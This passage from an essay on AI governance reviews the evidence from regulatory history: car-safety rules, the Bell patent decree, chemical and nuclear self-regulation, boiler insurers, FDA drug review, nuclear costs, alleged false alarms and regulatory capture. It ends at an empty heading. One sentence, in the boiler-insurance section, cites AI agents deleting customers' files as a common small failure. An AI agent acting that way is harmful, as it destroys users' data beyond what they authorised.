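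Liability came late for Purdue, which paid more than $600 million in 2007 for misleading marketing of OxyContin, eleven years after the drug's launch. In 2010 alone, it sold $3.1 billion of the drug.

### Car safety and Peltzman's objection

A rule that makes a product safer might not save lives if people respond by taking more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that this had happened with cars. From the mid-1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded dashboards, steering columns that collapse in a crash and other safety equipment. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman used data from the years before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and found that about as many did die. His figures over time suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars but more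 pedestrians were being hit, and he reasoned that drivers go faster when they feel protected.

The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it depended on a forecast, and small changes in the forecast can make a 20% effect appear or vanish. Leon Robertson, a critic of Peltzman, made a more direct comparison. He used fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978 to compare cars built before the rules with cars built after them, which were driven on the same roads. If Peltzman was right, the newer cars should have killed more pedestrians per mile, and they did not. Robertson estimated that the rules had saved about 37,000 lives in those four years. This number is uncertain as well, because old cars differ from new ones in other ways, including who drives them.

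Seat belt laws provided a cleaner test because states passed them at different times. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav published a study covering all the states from 1983 to 1997. A law that let police stop a car just because someone wasn't wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, roughly twice as much as a law without that power. Deaths fell as more people wore belts, and they found no significant sign that drivers became more careless. The laws saved fewer lives than the government had forecast, however.

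Peltzman identified a real possibility, but the effect turned out to be small for seat belts. It might be larger elsewhere. Someone who trusts an AI system's safeguards may stop checking its answers, and nobody can predict from seat belt data how often that will happen.

### The decree that opened Bell's patents

Antitrust law protects competition rather than safety, but the US government has also used it to control a powerful technology company. In 1949 it sued to break up the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones and whose laboratories had recently invented the transistor. The Defense Department lobbied against a breakup, and in 1956 the government and Bell settled. Bell had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and let anyone in the country use its existing patents without charge. There were 7,820 of these patents, 1.3% of all those in force in the United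 States.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) matched Bell's patents with similar patents owned by others and counted how often later inventors cited each group. In the 2017 version, they estimate that citations of Bell's patents by other companies rose by 17% in the first five years. The rise was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, compared with about 6% among large, old companies. This difference makes sense because small firms find it hardest to negotiate a licence from a very large company.

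But there was no increase in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a rival could now use Bell's patents to build a better telephone but would have had nobody to sell it to.

Citations are only a rough measure of invention, and some inventions never get a patent. Bell was also unusual because regulators set the profit it could earn, so it lost little by giving up its patents, and it cut back its own follow-on inventions only modestly. A company that depends on its patents for profit might stop doing research if it expected to have to give them up.

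The decree is a good precedent for increasing competition in AI, but a poor one for addressing safety concerns. Patents are public, so the decree gave people permission to use inventions they could already read about. Forcing a developer to hand over a model would irreversibly release something secret, including whatever makes the model dangerous.

### What the successful measures share

In 1853, an inspector could keep a steamboat from carrying passengers before its boiler burst. The prescription forms gave five states a record of who was prescribing OxyContin from the month it went on sale. Under the broader Superfund rule, the EPA could collect from a parent company after its subsidiary ran out of money. None of these measures depended on an injured person discovering what had happened and proving whose fault it was. That dependence was the greatest weakness of the 1838 steamboat law and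 the early lawsuits against DuPont.

It is harder to know which part of each measure caused its effect. The 1852 law introduced inspections, boiler standards and licences together, so we can't separate their effects using the accident figures. The prescription forms collected information, but they may have saved lives mainly by being inconvenient enough to deter doctors, and therefore Purdue. A state that replaced them with a quick electronic record would have the same information but might lose most of the benefit. We also hear more about laws that changed something, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

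The same measure can produce different results in different settings. In the 1970s, researchers put a third brake light on taxis and company cars, and some comparisons showed about half as many rear-end crashes. The government made the light compulsory on new cars from the 1986 model year. Once drivers were used to it, it prevented only about 4% of rear-end crashes, though that was still worth the small cost. Similarly, the decree on Bell's patents had a large effect in some industries and none in another.

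I therefore trust these studies more about the direction of an effect than about its size. Making parent companies liable should matter for an AI start-up with little money, or for a subsidiary that a large company sets up to hold its riskiest products. It should matter much less for a developer that already sells its models directly and can pay ordinary claims. The findings on inspection are the hardest to apply to AI. A boiler inspector could pump in water at more than the working pressure and see whether the boiler held, and boilers burst often enough for Congress to find out within a few years that its first law had failed. No test of an AI model gives as clear an answer as the water test did.

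## Studies of industries that policed themselves

Companies in a dangerous industry have a reason to watch each other, because a disaster at one can bring public anger and stricter laws on all of them. Some industries have therefore tried self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own safety rules. Jennifer Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them in industries that citizens and officials considered unsafe or untrustworthy. The chemical and nuclear industries each adopted such a programme after a disaster.

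### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to repair its reputation on its own. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members.

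The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. A company could meet the demand for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the first decade, the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

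King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether self-policing worked without penalties. They used the same kind of toxic-release reports as Akey and Appel, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far above or below that amount it was.

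Companies that polluted more than was typical for their type of business were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 only non-members began improving faster. King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. When they compared each company's performance as a member and as a non-member, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though this was a weak test because few companies had joined or left.

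Self-selection is also a problem, because if companies join when they find pollution hard to cut, their slow progress may have nothing to do with the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Suppose New Jersey presses Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, because it has to do some of the work anyway, but New Jersey's pressure doesn't directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana. They used reasons for joining like this one to separate the effect of membership from the effect of which companies choose to join.

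They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership set a plant back about four years. The method assumes that a company like Dow doesn't use what it learns at a plant in New Jersey to clean up one in Louisiana. If it does, the method would make the programme look better than it was, so a breach of this assumption can't explain the increase in pollution. But the 15.9% estimate is not robust. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and mostly found no difference between members and non-members. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

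King and Lenox suggest that membership might make a company worse because a shared label hides differences between members. If every member can display it, neighbours and regulators find it harder to tell which ones are dirty, and a dirty company under less pressure has less reason to spend money on cleaning up. They also point out that the members were protecting a reputation. A chemical association can improve public opinion without reducing pollution, whereas a union of fishermen has to stop overfishing because publicity won't bring back the fish.

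The results for accidents were much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, a reduction of roughly 15% from the same baseline. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

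A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers. A manager who learns a safer procedure at an industry meeting has good reason to use it, even if no one checks. Steady pollution mostly hurts other people, so learning how to reduce it isn't enough to make a manager act.

The industry later added outside checks. Its reply to Lenox, printed in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), mentioned a modernised management system and a new security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 all members needed outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of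 accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. Certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system, which a company can have while still polluting heavily.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough and the industry should also set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. By the end of 1980 every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

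INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO inspected each plant about every 17 months, against standards higher than the legal minimum. INPO grades the plants and shows the grades to its members' chief executives at a private meeting. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a 1994 book about INPO, thought embarrassment in front of other chief executives was one of its strongest tools.

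Utilities also have money at stake, because INPO sends its inspection reports to an insurer that they own jointly. The insurer covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement electricity during a long shutdown. Jack Devanney, a blogger who harshly criticizes the federal regulator, writes that insuring a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible.

Devanney also thinks that utilities created INPO because the law made them insure each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than one plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) puts the total cover at about $660 million. But at that time each reactor's share was at most $5 million per accident, which would hardly have worried a company that had spent hundreds of millions building a reactor. Utilities had more to fear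 from the government and the public. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made the owners of other reactors from the same manufacturer shut them down for modifications.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant. For years it criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, without much effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and the plant began losing money every day. Peer pressure worked much better after that. INPO told the owner's directors that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

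GAO found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's inspections in place of its own. However, in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO keeps its warnings private, so the public did not hear about problems such as badly adjusted relief valves. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway.

INPO argued that plant staff would be less frank if its reports were public. This is a reasonable defence of secrecy because the NRC's inspectors at each plant have to read the reports. Without that access, the secrecy would be much like DuPont's.

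### How much safer the reactors became

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied how often 47 American reactors had to shut down unexpectedly. Such shutdowns usually follow an equipment failure or operator error, and sudden ones put great stress on the plant. Compared with 1976–1979, the risk of an unexpected shutdown was 20% lower in 1980–1985 and 49% lower in 1986–1991.

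The riskiest plants improved most. Of the 15 with the highest risk before the accident, 12 became significantly better, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest risk. Some of this could be luck evening out, but David and colleagues doubt it because the best plants did not get worse. Improvement normally slows as plants age, but these plants improved faster after 1985, when new training and inspections had had time to work.

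The NRC was getting tougher in the same years, so the study can't separate its effect from INPO's. Unexpected shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of danger. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's other reactor had the lowest risk of all 47 by that measure, but it had the same valve flaw that played a major part in the accident.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The damage had grown for years while INPO and the NRC inspected the plant.

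### Reactors sold to profit-seeking owners

In the 1980s, most nuclear plants belonged to utilities that charged regulated prices based on their costs. Around 2000, about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that had been sold to new owners with reactors that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. The reactors with new owners had fewer fires, fewer malfunctions that disrupted power and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers were exposed to less radiation. They also produced more electricity.

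In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners took better care of their plants because shutdowns cost them so much. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run, each day out of service costs its owner $720,000, and a safety problem can keep a reactor shut for months. A regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers, so it had less reason to restart a reactor quickly.

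Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in this kind of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a 2019 *Comment*. The claim that the sales made reactors safer is therefore doubtful, but neither side found that the sales made reactors more dangerous, which is enough to reject any simple rule that profit harms safety.

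The data can't show that profit prevents catastrophes, because catastrophes are too rare to appear in them. Owners would also pay only part of the cost of a catastrophe, because the law limits their liability. Hausman also warns that the result depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant, and that an owner about to close a plant may skip repairs. An AI developer has the same incentive as a plant owner only if a safety problem takes its model off the market. If it can keep selling the model while it looks for a fix, it loses much less money.

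### Inspectors who pay for their mistakes

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, the year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded. Its inspectors examined a boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterwards. If they passed a bad boiler and it burst, the company paid. Inspectors under the 1838 steamboat law, by contrast, collected a fee from the boat's owner and lost nothing if they were wrong.

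Fire insurers did something similar for electricity. In 1894 they began supporting the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products and lets manufacturers put its label on those that pass. Manufacturers pay for the tests, so the laboratory has some reason to please them, but its label is valuable only as long as insurers, shops and building officials trust it.

Both businesses have lasted well over a century, so customers evidently found them useful. It is harder to say how many lives they saved, because owners who chose to insure their boilers were probably more careful in the first place. Private inspection also didn't remove the need for law. Massachusetts introduced boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people.

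Insurers could learn which boilers were dangerous because boilers burst often. An insurer of AI catastrophes would have almost no past losses to learn from. It could learn more from smaller, frequent failures, such as AI agents deleting customers' files.

### A nuclear-style body for AI

Akhil Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), argues that AI developers should learn from the nuclear industry's self-regulation. He says each developer depends on the others' restraint, because if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the others may feel free to do the same. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential but thinks developers can act sooner, before an accident destroys their credibility. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, takes the opposing side in *Why AI safety requires more than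 industry self-regulation*, arguing that developers' own rules are not enough and that somebody must ensure their decisions serve the public.

INPO did better than Responsible Care, but the two differed in several ways. King and Lenox note that INPO had fewer members, that those members competed less, and that the NRC could punish any member that ignored INPO. Hausman's study suggests that competition alone doesn't ruin safety, since reactors remained at least as safe after their owners began to compete. The studies of certification suggest that outside auditors achieve little if nothing happens to a company that performs badly. The threat of punishment is the best remaining explanation. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King likewise says that effective programmes judge members clearly and impartially, and discipline them with outside pressure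 from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

AI developers in the United States don't face that threat yet. No federal agency can order an unsafe model off the market, although the bill under discussion in the Senate would create that power. The European Commission can already require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. An industry body could expel a member, but that would hurt the member only if customers or insurers insisted on membership. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors may punish each other. The insurer Trout proposes, which the developers would own jointly, would help because it could refuse to cover a company that failed its inspections.

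AI developers do share some of the risk, because there are only a few of them and a disaster at one could bring strict laws on all. But the chemical companies shared a reputation too, and it didn't make them cut pollution. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that when the whole industry suffers from a failure, each company is tempted to let the others do the work. AI developers also compete far more directly than utilities did. A utility in Ohio won few customers when a reactor in Pennsylvania closed, but a business that loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Google within days. A moderate accident at one developer could therefore benefit its rivals.

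That rivalry would also make peer inspection awkward. Utilities could lend each other staff because they had few trade secrets to protect. An AI developer would have to show its unreleased models to its competitors' employees, so an AI industry body would need its own inspectors.

Another weakness is that developers have no agreed measure of how safe a model is, whereas anyone can count how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. The incident reports that California now requires could become such a measure if companies report the same kinds of event in the same way. Even then, a low count might mean only that an accident like Three Mile Island hasn't happened yet.

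On present evidence, AI developers are few and share some risks, but they lack a strong American regulator, effective sanctions and good measures. A safety body would still be useful for sharing information about accidents, where a company's interests and the public's often coincide. It would be much less reliable at persuading members to delay a profitable model that mainly endangers other people.

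Congress would do better to create the regulator before the industry body, or at the same time. The NRC could already close reactors when the utilities founded INPO. An industry body founded before a regulator had such power would start out more like Responsible Care. That program was a publicity effort to stave off regulation, according to a study of the chemical association's confidential documents cited by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger.

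## Where regulation failed: lost benefits and captured agencies

Regulation strong enough to shut down a dangerous reactor can also keep a useful drug from patients. The people harmed by that mistake are hard to identify, because nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved. An agency can also protect the companies it oversees from their competitors. Both failures have happened many times, and people who want light rules for AI have good reason to bring them up.

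### Innovation without permission

*Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer 2016) gives the fullest version of their argument. Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, thinks the law should allow new technologies by default and make anyone who wants to restrict one show why. He opposes the precautionary principle, which he describes as the belief that developers should have to prove a technology harmless before using it.

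Nobody can prove a new technology safe without trying it, and forbidding trials also leaves existing dangers in place. Suppose driverless cars would kill half as many people as human drivers do. A rule that kept them off the road until they killed nobody would allow thousands of avoidable deaths a year. Thierer, who likes former congressman Jim Cooper's remark that "the future has no lobbyists," adds that people fear what is new and vivid, and that established companies exploit those fears to protect older products.

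Thierer accepts that governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and he thinks precaution may make sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. In *Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025), he asked Congress to suspend most state AI laws for a "learning period", arguing that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products already cover the harms. After the 2026 midterms, Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) again urged light rules that address core concerns.

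Thierer's five conditions work badly on the cases in the earlier sections. The diseases linked to PFOA took years to appear, so the harm was not immediate. In 1925 nobody could show that leaded gasoline would probably poison the public. DuPont kept much of the evidence on PFOA in its own files, which weakens a reply Thierer could make, that regulators should act once the evidence arrives. The conditions also work badly for unlikely disasters. A 5% chance of an accident that kills a million people is not "highly probable", yet the expected toll is 50,000 deaths.

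His main point survives this. Delay has victims too, and the best evidence on how many comes from medicine.

### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to block a new drug that its maker had not shown to be safe. Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on a different complaint, that companies charged high prices for new drugs that barely worked. In 1962, Congress amended the law to make companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over tests on people.

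Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–1962 to 16.1 a year in 1963–1970. Peltzman used the earlier period to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, and from this he predicted that companies would go on launching about 41 a year. The forecast rests on only 15 years of data, but a comparison with Britain supports it. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

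The missing drugs included good ones, and Peltzman estimated that patients lost more by not getting them than they saved on bad ones. He inferred the drugs' value from what patients and doctors had been willing to buy, and expert ratings of the drugs led to the same conclusion. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on patients' spending on drugs.

This estimate may be too high. Chemists may have already made the easy discoveries, although that should have hurt Britain as well. More importantly, Peltzman left safety out of this calculation and covered it in a separate, longer study. The 5–10% is therefore the cost of making companies prove that drugs work, without subtracting the benefit of injuries prevented by the new controls on testing.

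The most famous of those injuries came from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking its American distributor for better safety data and never approved it. She did this under the old law, as Peltzman points out. Thalidomide is therefore strong evidence for letting an agency block an unsafe product before sale, but it does little to support the additional requirement to prove effectiveness. The distributor had, however, already given the drug to American doctors as an "experiment" with little supervision, a gap that the 1962 law narrowed.

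William Wardell, a pharmacologist who compared the United States and Britain, called the American delay the "drug lag". He estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Britain later restricted practolol because it damaged some patients' eyes. Similar drugs without that side effect do save lives after heart attacks, so the lag did harm, but approving practolol quickly would have exposed American patients to the risk of eye damage.

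In 1992 Congress tried to speed up drug review. Drug companies began paying fees, which the FDA used to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. The typical review of an ordinary new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe cost no more than about 56,000 years, so the gain was at least three times the loss.

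The deadlines also did harm, however. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs in the two months before a deadline. Harvard Gazette (2008) reports that these drugs were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn later as drugs approved in the months after a deadline. Patients can still gain on average from getting drugs a year sooner, even if the risk of withdrawal rises from 2% to 5%. But Carpenter's result suggests that hiring more reviewers was better than setting deadlines for them. The 30-day federal window for examining frontier models is a similar deadline, and it will work badly if the agencies have too few experts to finish in a month.

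An FDA official who approves a deadly drug may have to explain it to Congress, while one who delays a good drug rarely hears from the people it would have saved. This gives the agency a reason to be too slow. Politicians don't welcome hearing about these delays either, and an essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that early studies of the delays, known as the drug lag, received. An AI regulator would face the same lopsided blame unless someone were responsible for measuring the harm done by delay.

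### Why American reactors became so expensive

Nuclear power is the other standard example of a technology that regulation is said to have stifled. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the most widely used cost figures in 2016. In 2010 dollars and excluding interest, a 1,000-megawatt American reactor begun in the late 1960s cost about $600 million to $900 million. Most reactors still under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979 cost $3 billion to $6 billion for the same capacity.

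The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed the regulator. In a 1990 book he reported that new requirements during the 1970s had raised the steel needed for a nuclear plant of a given output by 41%, the concrete by 27%, the piping by 50% and the electrical cable by 36%. Rule changes halfway through construction added to the cost, because workers had to tear out finished work while the utility went on paying interest.

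But materials rose far less than costs did. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that about 70% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision, rather than equipment and the labour to install it. Either side can cite this result, because poor management and redesigning a plant to satisfy a new rule both raise those expenses.

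Other countries offer a partial test. Reactor construction costs rose much less in France than in the United States, and according to Lovering and colleagues they fell in South Korea. Both countries regulated reactors, but they built the same few designs repeatedly, while American utilities ordered many different ones. Critics replied that nobody had independently checked the Korean figures and that leaving out interest hides the cost of delay. More recently, the two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. A new licensing process was meant to prevent late changes, but the builders still struggled with unfinished designs and inexperienced contractors.

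Utilities were also losing interest in reactors before the accident. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that by late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished projects and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Regulation probably explains a substantial part of the rise in costs, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from those of other causes, and some of the spending made plants safer. For example, the NRC tightened its fire rules after a worker with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 that disabled many of its safety systems.

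The harm from doing without reactors is easier to measure. After Germany began closing its reactors in 2011, coal replaced much of their electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Germany's government had compared nuclear power with an ideal of safety rather than with coal, the practical alternative.

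### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In a chapter that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner tried to count how often governments regulate a danger that turns out not to exist. They searched the literature, interviewed experts in industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation or a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation.

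To count as a false alarm, a case had to pass two tests. A government must have acted against a suspected risk, and scientists must later have had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not there. About a third of the 88 cases failed because the risk was real, as with acid rain. In another third the evidence was still unsettled. The others failed for one of three reasons:

- No government had acted. Many parents feared that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism, for instance, but health agencies kept recommending it.
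- The critics had looked at only one of several possible harms.
- The complaint was really about side effects of the remedy. A ban on nitrites in bacon would have reduced a cancer risk but increased the risk of botulism, so the US government limited nitrites instead of banning them.

Only four cases remained. In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra corn as a precaution against a crop disease that did little damage that year. From 1977 it required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. For about twenty years the FDA approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food. In 1976 President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu that never spread. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralysing illness.

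Hansen and Tickner's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The list is not a sample of all regulations, so four false alarms out of 88 cases doesn't give an error rate. They also don't count unsettled cases as false alarms, although proving that something is harmless is extremely hard. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had at that point classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. If half of the unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, and governments had acted in all of them, the count would rise from four to about nineteen. Mobile phones were among the unsettled cases, and in 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that they probably don't cause brain cancer.

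A bigger problem is that the definition of a false alarm depends on whether the risk was real, while critics often complain that a rule cost more than reducing the risk was worth. A rule that costs $1 billion to prevent one case of food poisoning would not be a false alarm. Neither would the 1962 drug amendments, since useless drugs did exist. Hansen and Tickner deny that nuclear power was a false alarm partly because reactors were expensive, but if Cohen is right, regulation helped make them expensive.

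Two of the four remaining cases, the corn and the vaccine, did not involve restrictions on a company's product. In the vaccine case, a government deployed a technology too fast. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu began to spread, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Storing the vaccine would have protected the public at much lower risk, and governments often overlook this option when they argue about whether to act now or wait.

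### The internet in the 1990s

Thierer's favourite precedent is the internet. In its 1997 framework for online commerce, the Clinton administration told governments to avoid "undue restrictions" and to let the internet develop as a market. A year earlier, Congress had passed Section 230, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Thierer's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution*, published by the R Street Institute, credits this approach with an industry that produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, a tenth of the American economy. It adds that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American and hardly any are European.

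Those figures don't show how much smaller the industry would have been under stricter rules. The United States also had a single large market, plenty of venture capital, forgiving bankruptcy law and universities that attracted engineers from around the world. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* argues that such deeper legal and institutional features explain American success and that the European Union has failed to reproduce them.

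The EU's privacy regulation is better evidence for Thierer. After it took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the rate of new ones fell by half, according to a 2022 study by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues. Some of the lost apps presumably abused people's data, which the regulation was meant to stop. But halving the rate of new apps is a large loss, even though nobody can name the apps that were never released.

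The internet also owed a good deal to government. Public money paid for the early network. In 1968 the federal communications regulator required the Bell System to let customers attach other companies' equipment to its telephone lines. This rule later allowed people to plug in modems without Bell's consent, which is part of the reason innovators needed no permission.

Light rules left several problems unsolved. Ira Magaziner, who helped write the 1997 framework, expected the internet to make censorship "effectively impossible" and push dictatorships towards democracy, but neither happened. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta, 2025) credits the light approach with investment and creativity but notes that fraud, poor security and digital monopolies followed. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) adds secrecy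 and the mass collection of personal data, and compares the situation to software patched so often that every new feature is harder to add. AI companies now train their models on data from the web, often in data centres owned by the same large firms that nobody regulated earlier.

Light rules probably helped the internet grow, though by an unknown amount. They also let a few companies become large enough to fight later rules effectively, a drawback that would not have been visible in 1997.

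### Agencies that served the industry

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a government can do things they can't do alone, such as keep out new competitors or stop prices from falling. This contradicted the usual view that governments regulated industries to protect the public.

The public allows this because each person loses so little. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and splits the money equally among five companies. Each company gains $20 million a year and will pay lawyers and lobbyists to keep the rule, but no customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $1. Officials also come to depend on companies for information, as the FAA did with Boeing.

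The Civil Aeronautics Board fits the theory almost perfectly. From 1938 it decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled airlines, and it approved none. The board did not control flights within California or Texas, and airlines there often charged about half as much as those it regulated did for similar distances.

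Congress deregulated airline routes and fares in 1978 and later closed the Civil Aeronautics Board. New airlines started and fares fell, although some small towns needed subsidies to keep their flights, and later mergers reduced competition again. The FAA continued to regulate safety, and flying kept getting safer. Similarly, a government can check whether an AI model is dangerous without deciding how many companies may build one.

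Capture is common but not inevitable. The end of the board is also hard to reconcile with Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. Most of the large airlines opposed deregulation and lost, and the board's last chairmen helped to dismantle their own agency. Nor does the theory easily explain the lead rules of the 1970s, which the industry fought.

An industry can benefit from a law that looks like a defeat, as cigarette makers did in 1965. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission decided that packs and advertisements should warn that smoking was dangerous and could cause death from cancer. Congress overrode it the following year with a law that required only the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and only on packs. The law also barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969, and barred states from requiring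 any other health warning on packs.

The tobacco companies, which were still telling the public that scientists disagreed, had avoided a stronger warning and rules that differed from state to state. They could now also defend themselves in court by saying that every smoker had read the warning. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1969 law, which had replaced the 1965 one, blocked some lawsuits over information omitted from later advertisements.

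This history is relevant when Congress considers overriding state AI laws. A single national rule has advantages, since a small company can't easily follow fifty different state rules. But if the national rule is weaker than California's and also blocks lawsuits, it will help AI developers about as much as the 1965 federal cigarette labeling law helped tobacco companies.

Stigler's theory also partly supports Yann LeCun's suspicion of AI companies that ask for regulation. A $10 million test is a trivial expense for Google but could put a start-up out of business. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that the stockbrokers'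 body enforces laws passed by Congress under a government agency's oversight. Without such laws and oversight, the largest developers would be writing rules for their own future competitors. California reduces the problem by applying its strictest duties only to the largest developers.

### Strine's limits on political spending

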